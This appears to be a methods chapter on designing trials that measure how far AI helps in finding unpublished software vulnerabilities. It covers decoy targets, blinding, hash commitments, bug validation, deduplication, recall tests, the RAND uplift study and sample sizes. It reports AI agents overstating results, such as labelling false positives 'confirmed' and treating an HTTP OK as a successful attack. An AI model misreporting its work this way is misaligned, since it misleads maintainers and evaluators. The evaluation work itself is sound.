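As described earlier, participants who know that every target contains a bug have an advantage because they know it is worth continuing. If some targets are decoys, in which the evaluators know of no bug, participants have to judge for themselves when to stop, as in a real search. Decoys also show how often people and models report bugs that aren't there.

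Decoys give much less protection against outsiders. If a list of 12 real targets and 12 decoys leaks, an attacker who spends $20,000 searching each program would need $480,000 to cover them all, instead of $240,000 without the decoys. The extra cost might deter a lone criminal but probably not a government.

A good decoy resembles the real targets in size, age, language and instructions. If the target is open source, a different program of a similar kind is a safer decoy than a copy of the target with the bug fixed, because comparing the copy with the public version would reveal the unpublished fix. A participant could do this at home after memorising a few lines, or a model could do it from its memory of the code. If the real targets are on Project Zero's public list, the decoys should be too, or participants could tell them apart by looking them up beforehand.

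A decoy, which is a target with no known bug, may still contain a real one. So the evaluators have to examine every report on a decoy before counting it as a false alarm, and send real bugs to the maintainer. Participants should know in advance that some targets may have no known bug, but not which ones.

The staff who run the sessions should not know the answers either. A supervisor who knows the answer may look interested when a participant opens the right file, answer a question more fully or allow five more minutes. Written instructions can give similar hints, as Heelan's instructions to o3 did.

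One team can build and grade the tasks while another team, which does not know the bugs, runs the sessions from a fixed script. If a participant asks something the script does not cover, the session staff send the question in writing to someone on the first team, without saying who asked or whether that person has access to AI. The answer then goes to everyone working on that target. In trials of AI agents alone, the person who writes the prompts should not know the bugs either. These rules also reduce the number of people who could leak an answer.

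### Proving what the answer key said

Secrecy makes the results hard for outsiders to trust, because they cannot tell whether the evaluator had a real answer key at the start or changed it after seeing the AI's answers. A hash commitment solves part of this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number, and changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different number.

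Carlini and colleagues used this method in April 2026, when most of the bugs that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. They published 15 hashes of vulnerability reports and exploits, made with a function called SHA-3-224, and undertook to release the documents later. Each hash is 56 characters long. An evaluator could commit to an answer key in the same way:

1. Save the final answer key and scoring rules as a file, *d*.
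2. Generate a random value, *r*, of 32 bytes and store it with the file.
3. Join the two and calculate the hash, *c* = SHA-3-224(*r* followed by *d*).
4. Publish *c* before the first session, in a place where an independent party records the date.
5. Publish *d* and *r* once users have the fix.

Anyone can then repeat the calculation. If the result matches *c*, the evaluator had that exact file on the day the hash appeared.

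The method needs a hash function with pre-image resistance, so that nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and collision resistance, so that nobody can produce two files with the same hash. Carlini and colleagues say they rely on pre-image resistance, but only collision resistance stops a dishonest evaluator from preparing two different answer keys with the same hash in advance. Finding such a pair for SHA-3-224 by trial and error would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

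The random value stops people from guessing a short document from its hash. Suppose the file contained only a sentence giving the project, the function and the type of bug. With 1,000 likely projects, 10,000 functions in each and 20 types of bug, there would be 200 million possible sentences. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second could find the match within 200 seconds. Adding 32 random bytes prevents this, because the guesser would also have to guess the bytes. Carlini and colleagues mention no random value. Even without one, a full report would be very hard to guess word for word, though a very short exploit might not be.

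A matching hash proves only that someone had the file when they published the hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hash does not show what is in the file, which could even be empty. After the release, readers can see the contents, but they still have to check how severe the bug was and whether it was new, since someone could hash a copy of an old advisory. The hash also doesn't show who found the bug, or whether a model found it without help.

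An evaluator could also cheat by publishing many hashes and later revealing only the convenient ones. A promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date prevents this, because readers can count any that are missing. Anthropic set its deadline at 135 days after reporting each bug to the maintainer.

The description published with a hash can reveal more than the hash does. Carlini and colleagues did not name the virtual machine monitor (a program that runs several simulated computers on one machine) in which Mythos Preview had found a bug. But they said that it was in production use and written in a memory-safe language, and that the bug was an out-of-bounds write in one of the few operations that the language doesn't protect. Only a handful of programs fit that description, and an agent could search those operations in each one. A trial's hash needs no more description than "answer key, version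 1."

With a separate hash for each task, the evaluator can reveal each answer as soon as that bug is fixed, without waiting for the slowest vendor. To hide the number of tasks, the evaluator can put these hashes in a list and publish only the hash of the list until the first answer is ready.

Researchers can publish the results before the answers if they leave out the names of the affected programs. Reporting that "the group with AI found six of the 12 bugs" endangers nobody, but a breakdown by program or type of bug might. Vendors and reporters should be able to check the text before the full release. Google, for example, lets researchers propose edits to their bounty reports or stay anonymous before it publishes them. Transcripts need the closest check, because a model may have described a second bug that nobody has reported yet.

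## Confirming that a bug is real and new

A published hash cannot show that a bug report is correct, so evaluators have to check every bug before adding it to an answer key, and every unexpected report that comes in during a trial. They need to know whether the bug exists, matters for security, is distinct from the other finds and is new.

A report can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, most of the real bugs that Anthropic reported in Firefox were not vulnerabilities. A hundred crashes may come from one mistake in the code, and a serious bug that looks new may have been reported to the maintainer a month earlier.

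### What "new" can mean

People call a bug "new" in at least four senses, and evaluators can check some of them much better than others.

| Sense of "new" | How to check | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from public records | Search databases, bug trackers, mailing lists and code changes | Good evidence for the day of the search, though an obscure record may escape it |
| Unknown to the maintainer | Ask the maintainer | A clear answer, if the maintainer replies and keeps good records |
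| Absent from the model's training data | Compare dates, or have the developer search the data | Proof if the faulty code is newer than all the data; otherwise indirect evidence |
| Unknown to anyone | No complete check exists | Evidence can disprove it, but nobody can prove it |

Which sense of "new" matters depends on the purpose of the trial. The bug must be absent from public records if participants may use a search engine, and from the training data if the trial is meant to measure a model's reasoning. The danger to users depends on whether attackers know about the bug, which public records may not show. Attackers were preparing to use CVE-2025-6965, a 2025 SQLite flaw, before it appeared in public records.

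Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data for a description of the bug, but they can search public records thoroughly. If nobody had described the bug in public, a description is unlikely to be in data collected from the web. The developer could also have trained on private material, such as users' conversations, which only the developer can search. That search is difficult because the data will often include the vulnerable code, so the developer has to look for text that describes the flaw and can miss a description in unusual words.

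Evaluators should claim only what they checked. They should write "We found no public record on 1 December, and the maintainer had no earlier report" rather than "Nobody knew about this bug", because others can test the first claim but not the second. If the bug came from a bounty programme, the maintainer already knows about it, so evaluators can claim only that they found no public record of it and that no one else has reported it.

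### Checking a report step by step

1. Build the latest version of the program on a clean machine and run the proof of concept there. A crash on the finder's own machine may come from an old version, an unusual setting or a file left over from an earlier attempt.
2. Watch the run with an oracle, such as AddressSanitizer for memory errors or a hidden flag for a break-in. Run ordinary input too, to make sure that the oracle stays silent when nothing is wrong.
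3. Trace the root cause, write the smallest fix that corrects it, and confirm that the proof of concept stops working.
4. Search vulnerability databases, the project's bug tracker, its mailing lists and its commit history for that root cause. Include forks (separately maintained copies of the code), where someone may have fixed the bug without mentioning security.
5. Ask the maintainer whether anyone has reported the bug privately. The question reveals the bug, so the evaluator should send a full report with it.
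6. Record the date, the exact version and the places searched. Repeat the search and the question to the maintainer on the day of the test.

Reviewers have to identify a bug's root cause before searching for earlier reports or fixes, because people describe the same flaw differently. The person who finds it may call it an integer overflow, while the developer who fixed it may have written "handle very large files". Searching for the name of the faulty function is more likely to find both descriptions.

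The proof of concept can also help find silent fixes. An evaluator can run it on every major fork and on the development version, then look closely at any version that doesn't crash. Someone may have fixed the bug there, or an unrelated change may have altered the memory layout so that the error no longer causes a crash. AddressSanitizer can often distinguish these cases because it can report the error even when the program would have kept running.

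### The new bugs that CyberGym found by accident

*CyberGym* shows how many apparent finds these steps can remove. Its agents had to write inputs that reproduced published bugs, and an input succeeded if it crashed the version before the fix but not the fixed version. In 759 cases, across 60 projects, the input crashed the fixed version too. Only 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest version of the program. After the team traced the causes by hand and removed duplicates, nine unreported bugs remained. Most of the other 724 inputs had presumably triggered flaws that developers had since fixed.

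Some crashes on the fixed versions came from the original bug, because the fix was incomplete. To find these, the team compared the crash reports from before and after the fix and inspected similar ones by hand. In GDAL, a library for map data, the developers needed three changes to fix a single flaw, and the agents crashed the program at the same place after the first change. Such a bug is still unfixed, but it is a poor test of discovery because the partial fix already shows where to look.

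The team also ran an open search on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which yielded seven new bugs, and GPT-5 caused 56, which yielded 22. Both models found four of the same bugs, so together they found 25. The nine bugs found by accident bring the total to 34.

Versions of the *CyberGym* paper differ on whether the number of previously unknown vulnerabilities is 34 or 35. The published abstract gives 34, but the introduction of the current version still lists ten accidental finds instead of nine, which would make the total 35. A recount can easily change the total by one, because deciding whether two crashes share a cause takes judgement.

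The 34 bugs are real, but many are probably minor. Thirteen are null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, and 11 are stack overflows, which the team links to input with too many nested layers. Both kinds usually crash a program without letting an attacker take control of it. When the team wrote the paper, four bugs had CVE numbers and developers had patched ten. Someone may already have reported a few of the bugs privately to maintainers, which running an input on the latest version cannot reveal.

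### Counting each bug once

Automated searches produce far more crashes than bugs. Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured the difference on cxxfilt, a small tool that turns the coded function names in compiled programs back into readable ones. They fuzzed an old version because developers had since fixed most of the bugs that the fuzzers found. They then built all 812 later versions in which the tool's source code had changed and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each one. If an input stopped crashing the tool in one of these versions, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed in that version.

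The team used AddressSanitizer and a similar tool so that a crash that disappeared by luck would not count as a fix. They read every change that stopped a crash, and split one large change into five because it repaired several bugs at once. They traced nearly all the inputs to nine bugs.

Fuzzing researchers usually had no such history and relied on shortcuts. One was the coverage profile, a record of which paths through the code an input takes. Another was the stack hash, a fingerprint of the functions that were active when the program crashed.

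| How crashes are grouped | Number of "bugs" | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| By coverage profile | 57,044 | about 6,300 times |
| By stack hash (last three functions) | 595 | 66 times |
| By the fix that stops them | 9 | – |

One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and 362 stack hashes. Stack hashes can also hide bugs, because about 16% of them belonged to more than one bug. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug, and both had hashes that other bugs shared, so a researcher who kept one input per hash could have missed that bug. *Igor*, by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, likewise reports that both shortcuts inflate the number of bugs and merge unrelated ones.

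Counting crashes instead of bugs can change the result of a comparison. When Klees and colleagues compared the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast, AFLFast produced many more "unique" crashes, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.066). A trial that scored two AI models by the crashes they found could overstate the difference between them in the same way.

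Their definition also works for AI reports. Two reports describe the same bug if one minimal fix blocks both attacks. An evaluator can apply the fix for one report and rerun the proofs of concept from all the others. If the fix is narrow, any report whose proof of concept stops working is a duplicate. A fix that switched off a whole feature would stop every attack on that feature and make several bugs look like one.

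CVE numbers also undercount bugs at companies other than Mozilla. According to CyberScoop, the security company Palo Alto Networks used 26 CVE numbers to publish 75 issues found with AI. Some of the company's flaws were serious only in combination. In such cases, the evaluator can record both the separate flaws and the complete attack, and decide before the trial which of them earns points.

### How often reports hold up

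Accounts from the spring of 2026 give very different pictures of how reliable AI bug reports are.

| Reports checked | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 112 Firefox reports from Claude Opus 4.6 | Mozilla | All real bugs |
| 198 reports from Claude Mythos Preview | Contractors working for Anthropic | 89% had exactly the right severity, 98% were within one level |
| AI findings in more than 130 Palo Alto Networks products | The company | About 30% false positives |
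| Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl from Mythos Preview | Curl's security team | One vulnerability, one ordinary bug, three false positives |

The Firefox result is strong evidence that errors are rare in that type of report. If the true error rate had been above about 2.6%, the chance of finding no errors in 112 reports would have been less than 5%. Carlini and colleagues credit AddressSanitizer for the lack of errors, so the result does not apply to reports that no such tool can check.

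The 198 reports used as evidence about severity were not a random sample. Anthropic first had the model review its own findings and discard those that were real but unimportant, then sent the most severe to the contractors. If nearly all of these reports deserve a high rating, a model that rates everything high will agree with the experts most of the time. Garrity's comparison with maintainers' ratings found much less agreement.

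Palo Alto's 30% false-positive rate comes from Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), which also reports that the rate varied widely with the information researchers gave the models. If 30% applied across all the products, the 75 real bugs would have come with about 32 false reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the rate fell as the company adapted the model to the software it was searching. The rate therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and evaluators should not assume that a rate measured on one product applies to another.

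In curl's case, the AI itself labelled its five findings "confirmed". Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that the security team spent several hours on them. Three were false positives that described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation, so the behaviour was real, but the developers did not accept it as a flaw. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. The AI's report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes. In this small sample, the AI was therefore good at noticing where code misbehaves but much worse at judging whether the misbehaviour was a security problem.

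How the AI checked its work may explain part of the contrast with Firefox. In the curl search, it rechecked each finding by reading the source code again, and it found no memory errors. An AI that misunderstands code on the first reading can misunderstand it the same way on the second. Axios reports that the network company Cisco found that telling a model to be more careful helped less than making it state claims in a checkable form and then verify them.

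Deciding whether a bug matters often means trying to exploit it. From the source code, it seemed that a standard defence would stop an attack on the FreeBSD bug. In this defence, the compiler places a marker value next to a block of memory, and the program halts if the marker is overwritten. Carlini and colleagues learned only by attacking the server that the compiler had left the marker out of this function. Detector reports can also be misleading, because detectors stop at the first error. A fuzzer had recorded one Linux bug as a read outside its allotted memory, which sounds fairly harmless. But the kernel then also wrote to the same place, and Mythos Preview built an attack on that write.

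Another AI used to screen reports can miss most of the invalid ones. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, gave language models the text of public HackerOne reports and asked whether each was valid. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time but recognised only 28% of the invalid reports. About 86% of the reports were valid, so a program that accepted every report would have been more accurate. GPT-5 is now an old model, and it could not run code in this test. But accuracy is misleading for any screener when most reports are valid, so an evaluator should check what share of the invalid reports it catches.

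Human reviewers have biases too. Zheng and colleagues found pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes, and the reporter with the higher reputation tended to get the better outcome. Reviewers in a trial should not know who wrote a report or whether AI helped.

### Why logic flaws are harder to confirm

One tool can detect memory errors in any program because they break rules that apply to all programs, but detecting a logic flaw requires knowing the rules of the specific program. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect validation when Mythos Preview reports logic flaws.

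Graylog, a program for managing computer logs, had a typical flaw of this type. Ordinary users were supposed to create access tokens, which work like passwords, only for their own accounts. Graylog checked whether a user was allowed to create tokens, but not whether the token was for that user's account. An ordinary user could therefore request a token for an administrator's account and then act as the administrator. According to *Discovery or Memorization?*, the server sends the same success message for this attack as for a legitimate request. Nothing crashes, and each step is an ordinary use of the program.

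An oracle for this flaw has to compare the person who requested the token with the account it opens. *Discovery or Memorization?* presents AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 tasks, each with its own oracle. In 59 tasks the oracle compares the program's stored data before and after the attack, in another 59 it looks for protected information in a response, and in 14 it watches for some other effect, such as a message to an outside server. The team tested each oracle on the vulnerable program, on a patched one and on normal use. They later reviewed every run and found no oracle errors.

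That level of certainty depended on published bugs, which came with an advisory and a fix. An unpublished logic flaw may have no fix to compare with and no written rule that it breaks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a Linux flaw in which the kernel deliberately reveals a memory address that helps attackers. The evaluator can show that the address leaks, but only the kernel's developers can say whether it should. It is therefore practical for evaluators to write down the rule that the attack breaks and get the maintainer to agree to it before building the oracle.

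Agents also misjudge their own success more easily when there is no crash to confirm it. In one AnonVul run, the model MiniMax M2.5 took an HTTP "OK" status as proof that its attack had worked, although the page showed that access was denied. About 14% of the failures came from misjudging results, including dismissing attacks that had worked.

### Hiding a program's name to test for recall

AnonVul is mainly meant to distinguish finding a flaw from remembering it. The team started with logic flaws published between January 2025 and March 2026 and hid clues that could identify the software. For example, they renamed Graylog "operations-console" and changed the address for creating tokens and 13 other details. They searched the source code for names and version numbers, then checked the running program's pages and responses for clues. They also changed clues that identify a program only in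 combination, such as a certain port together with a certain set of page addresses. Finally, they replayed the known attack to check that the flaw was still there.

Six AI systems then attempted each task twice, once with the source code and once without. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.11% of its attempts. Together, the six systems solved 63 of the 132 tasks. The main test did not include newer models, so the best score is not the limit of what current AI can do. The team tried GPT-6 Astra on ten of the unsolved tasks, but its provider's safeguards blocked every attempt.

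To measure the effect of the names, the team restored them in 20 tasks without revealing the flaws. The success rate rose from 21.25% (51 of 240 runs) to 40.83% (98 of 240). On the file-sharing program Copyparty, it rose from 2 of 12 runs to all 12.

Part of this increase may come from general knowledge of the software rather than recall of the bugs. A model that knows it is attacking Copyparty can use what it remembers about how the program works, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in one transcript. In 24.2% of the runs with names, the model mentioned old advisories or guessed at flaws typical of the product, but such guesses can be wrong. On Gitea, a program for hosting code, the model Kimi K2.6 spent its time on old vulnerabilities unrelated to the task. Transcripts can also miss knowledge that a model used without writing it down.

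Unpublished bugs would make the comparison more informative. Suppose that restoring the names raised the score by 20 percentage points on published bugs and by 12 points on unpublished bugs in the same programs. The model could not have remembered the unpublished bugs, so those 12 points would come from knowing the software. The remaining eight points would be a rough estimate of recall:

effect of recall ≈ rise on published bugs − rise on unpublished bugs

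The estimate assumes that the two sets of bugs are equally hard and that knowing the software helps equally with both. It would also need many more than 20 bugs, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another.

An easier check is to ask the model, before it sees any code, which flaws it knows of in the program. If it describes the test bug, the evaluator should drop the task. If it doesn't, it may still recall the bug once it sees the code. The evaluator should ask the same question about several other programs, so that the question doesn't reveal which one contains the test bug.

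Hiding names works less well on well-known code. A model that can reconstruct part of a program from memory, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's test, may recognise the code by its structure even when the files are renamed. Real attackers know the name of their target, so evaluators should run the tasks with and without the names and report both scores.

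## Turning the bugs into a fair trial

Even with a confirmed bug, a poorly chosen time limit, scoring rule or number of participants can produce a misleading result. A recent trial at RAND ran into several of these problems.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave only half of them AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

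The challenges covered network operations, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

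Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, but there were too few people to conclude that AI made no difference. In an invented example with 40 novices in each group, if 48% finished the easiest chain with AI and 30% without, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −3 to 39 points. The gap between novices and technical people would be even less certain.

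Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than speeding up every step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical people 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was significant. Comparing only finishers can mislead, because AI may help some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up. It is better to record everyone's time and treat an unfinished attempt as "longer than the limit".

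Models refused requests from half the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is the right measure for a product on sale. Its results are less informative about what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards.

In its summaries, RAND calls the tasks Capture the Flag challenges but doesn't say whether the discovery tasks used published, planted or unpublished bugs. Builders of such challenges usually plant a flaw or install software with a known one. The results are useful as a guide to running a trial, but not as evidence about unpublished bugs.

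### How quickly the tasks aged

In June 2026, four weeks after the trial report, RAND published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In the original trial, the human participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025.

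Tasks that were almost impossible for people using the best chatbots of August 2025 were easy for agents by April 2026. The models had improved, and an agent can also run commands itself instead of telling a person what to type. The retest doesn't show how much each difference contributed. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which made the task easier. Evaluators should restore a clean copy of the target before every attempt.

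Other tests have aged at a similar speed. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which estimated how long a task, timed by human experts, a model can complete half the time. For the best models tested, this was about three hours, and it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, after eight months it would be:

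3 × 2^(8/5.7) ≈ 7.9 hours

A larger token budget had a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer models had exceeded its forecast and solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its limited test suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

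An unpublished bug can stop being a useful test if every current agent finds it. Evaluators should run an agent alone on each task just before the trial. If the agent succeeds within an hour, the trial will mostly measure whether people can start an agent and leave it running. That may be worth measuring, but evaluators can do it with fewer unpublished bugs.

### Writing the task

The Lunary bug from *BountyBench*, which let a logged-in user delete someone else's project, can serve as an example. If it were still secret, the task might look like this:

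| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Change or delete another organisation's data | "Delete another user's project" would point to the faulty command |
| Scope | The web application only | People might otherwise attack the test equipment |
| Starting access | One ordinary account | The attack needs a login |
| Code | Full source, without later changes | Outside attackers can read it too |
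| Time | Eight hours | The same for both groups |
| Tools | Identical machines, manuals and debuggers | The AI group should not get a better set-up as well as AI |
| Proof | A script that works on a fresh copy | The result must not depend on leftovers from earlier attempts |

Participants need to know the objective, but its wording can hint at the bug. The safest method is to write the objective from a list of harms the vendor cares about, then ask someone who doesn't know the bug where they would look first.

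Giving people source code rather than only the compiled program may change the uplift as well as the difficulty. A model can read thousands of lines in minutes, so source code may help the AI group more. But compiled code could also widen the gap, because it is hard for novices to read and AI can explain it to them. For open-source targets, supplying the source makes sense because a real attacker would have it. An evaluator who wants to test both versions should give them to different people and report the results separately.

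An eight-hour session is practical for people but can be too short for an agent. Help Net Security reports that in the institute's Zero Energy network, the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Most of those runs would have counted as failures in an eight-hour session. The organisers could let agents work overnight and bring everyone back the next morning, as long as people without AI can leave fuzzers running too.

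The AI also has to stay the same throughout the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model began refusing more requests after an unannounced update. The evaluator should ask the provider to keep the model version, its safety filters and its tools unchanged until the trial ends.

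### Proof, partial credit and unexpected bugs

A participant may find a real vulnerability that isn't the one in the answer key. This causes little trouble if participants are graded on whether they reach the objective, as in FrontierCyber, where any bug that lets them change the other organisation's data earns full marks. The known bug still guarantees that the task has a solution. Graders should record which bug each participant used, because an unplanned route may be far easier than the intended one.

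A vulnerability that doesn't reach the objective should count in a separate total. So should a correct report that arrives without a working attack. One possible scale is:

| Level | What the participant has shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing correct |
| 1 | The faulty part of the code, with a reason |
| 2 | The root cause |
| 3 | An input that triggers the bug |
| 4 | The objective, on a fresh copy |

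Such a scale helps when few people finish, which is why some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring the steps of a complex task. But uplift at level 1 may only mean that AI is good at explaining code, as with RAND's onboarding effect, and someone who never gets past that level is no danger to users. The main result should therefore be the share of people who reach level 4. The organisers should also publish the shares at the other levels instead of adding up points.

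Partial credit also rewards guessing. Someone with an agent could submit 50 reports and name the right function in one of them by chance. Limiting everyone to three submissions per target prevents this and makes participants choose among their findings, as they would have to before reporting to a busy maintainer.

### Estimating difficulty from expert attempts

Nearly everyone failed RAND's harder chains, so any help from AI hardly showed in the results. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect, where everyone succeeds, has the same drawback. Evaluators can avoid both by asking a few experts who don't know the bug to attempt each task beforehand. The time the original finder took is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, because they may have come across the bug by accident or spent months learning the code.

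Suppose five experts have eight hours each. Three find the bug, after two, four and seven hours, and two give up at the limit. The average time of the three who succeeded is 4.3 hours, but this ignores the 16 hours that the other two spent without success. If the chance of finding the bug is the same in every hour, a better estimate is:

total hours of searching / number of finds = (2 + 4 + 7 + 8 + 8) / 3 ≈ 9.7 hours

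Leaving out the failures would make the task look more than twice as easy. Five people give only a rough estimate, because three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Each expert learns an unpublished bug and can no longer take part in the trial, so testing with many more of them would make the bug more likely to leak.

The time experts take to complete a task doesn't reliably predict how easy it will be for AI. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that at NeuroGrid, a hacking contest, the advantage of teams using AI varied about threefold across types of task. The evaluator therefore needs separate trial runs with AI, preferably done by people as skilled as the participants.

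### How many people a trial needs

If 2% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, a trial needs about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For two equal groups with success rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the number per group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.09 = 0.1096, and dividing by 0.08² gives 17.1. Multiplying by 7.85 gives 134.4, which rounds up to 135 people.

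*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effect of AI, because early false positives can mislead a young field. The table shows what this threshold would require.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 | 228 |
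| 5% | 10% | 432 | 733 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 | 100 |
| 30% | 48% | 112 | 189 |

Few trials are this large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 people, 5.2% completed the lab work with AI and 6.6% without, which is consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, researchers should state what a small sample can and cannot show.

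The need to keep a bug secret makes a large trial on it almost impossible. If each of 270 participants had a 1% chance of leaking the bug, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak would be 93%.

Giving each person several targets reduces the number of people the trial needs. Suppose everyone attempts four of 12 targets, and the correlation between one person's results on different targets is 0.2. One person's four attempts then provide as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 2.5, attempts by different people. The trial needs 135 / 2.5 = 54 people per group, and about 36 people see each bug. The chance that any given bug leaks falls to 30%, which is still high and is another reason to hold the sessions in the last few days before the vendor ships its fix.

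Adding participants cannot make up for having too few bugs. Suppose the true uplift varies between bugs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 12 bugs, this variation alone gives the average uplift a standard error of 15/√12, or 4.3 points. Even with thousands of participants, the margin of error would be more than eight points if the organisers wanted to generalise to other bugs of the same kind.

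### Assigning people and tasks

The organisers should assign people to the two groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. At NeuroGrid, 73% of teams with AI finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. But each team had entered as one type or the other, so skill or enthusiasm could explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depended on the measure. AI teams were 1.6 times as likely to finish at least one challenge, while the contest's organisers reported a solve-rate advantage for AI teams of 3.2 times overall and 1.69 times among the top 5%.

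In a small trial, chance can put most of the strong participants in one group. To reduce this risk, the organisers can first test everyone's hacking and AI skills, sort participants into bands by score and randomise within each band. Both groups should also face each target equally often, in random order, so that neither group gets the easier bugs or always attempts the hardest one when tired.

In a crossover trial, each person does some tasks with AI and others without. This removes much of the variation between people from the comparison, so the trial needs fewer participants. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help with patching vulnerabilities, used this design and aimed for 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research, describes pairs of hacking challenges with similar objectives but enough differences to limit learning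 from one to the next. Two groups took the two challenges in each pair in different orders.

A crossover trial, in which each participant works half the time with AI and half without, needs matched pairs of bugs, and real unpublished bugs rarely come in such pairs. Novices may also carry what AI taught them into the half without AI, which would hide some of the uplift. RAND's onboarding effect suggests this carryover could be large. Separate groups are therefore better for novices, while a crossover may suit experts who already know the methods.

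Both groups should work at the same time. If the people with AI went first and a fix became public a week later, only the other group could benefit from it. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested staggered sessions to stop the groups from talking. For unpublished bugs, separate rooms on the same day are better.

Participants assigned to work without AI may still use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. The organisers can remove most of the opportunity by supplying offline machines and finishing in one day. They can also ask afterwards whether anyone broke the rules, and promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay.

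The main analysis should count all participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they broke the rules. Those who cheat may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would make the group look better than it was. A second analysis should leave out the rule-breakers, as some experts would.

### How a leaked task can create uplift

Suppose that people really succeed on 10% of tasks with AI and 5% without, so the true uplift is 5 points. Now suppose that a fifth of the tasks have leaked into the model's training data, and that people with AI solve those 80% of the time. Their overall success rate becomes:

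0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%

The group without AI still succeeds 5% of the time, so the measured uplift is 19 points instead of 5. If *f* is the share of leaked tasks, and *q* and *p*₁ are the success rates with AI on leaked and unleaked tasks, the error is *f* × (*q* − *p*₁), or 0.2 × 70 = 14 points. A single leaked task out of 12 would add almost 6 points and more than double the measured uplift.

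Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error and can make the result look more convincing. Detecting the true difference between 5% and 10% takes 432 people per group, but the false difference between 5% and 24% would be significant in most trials with 50 per group.

When everyone can look up the answers, the trial understates the uplift instead. If both groups succeed on 80% of the leaked tasks, their overall success rates are 24% and 20%, and the measured uplift falls to 4 percentage points.

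Results for each task can help reveal a leak. If people with AI solve two tasks 80% of the time and the rest only 10%, someone should read the transcripts for those two and search again for public records of the bugs. The two bugs may simply be easy for AI, so a high score justifies investigating a task but not dropping it.

### When a bug becomes public during the trial

With 12 tasks, dropping one can change the result a great deal. If the average uplift is 8 points and one task has an uplift of 41, removing that task reduces the average to 5. The organisers therefore need to fix the rule before they see any scores. For example:

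1. Someone who cannot see the results checks every project's code, bug tracker and mailing lists each morning and asks the maintainers for news.
2. A bug counts as public from the first visible fix or description, even if the evaluator notices it days later.
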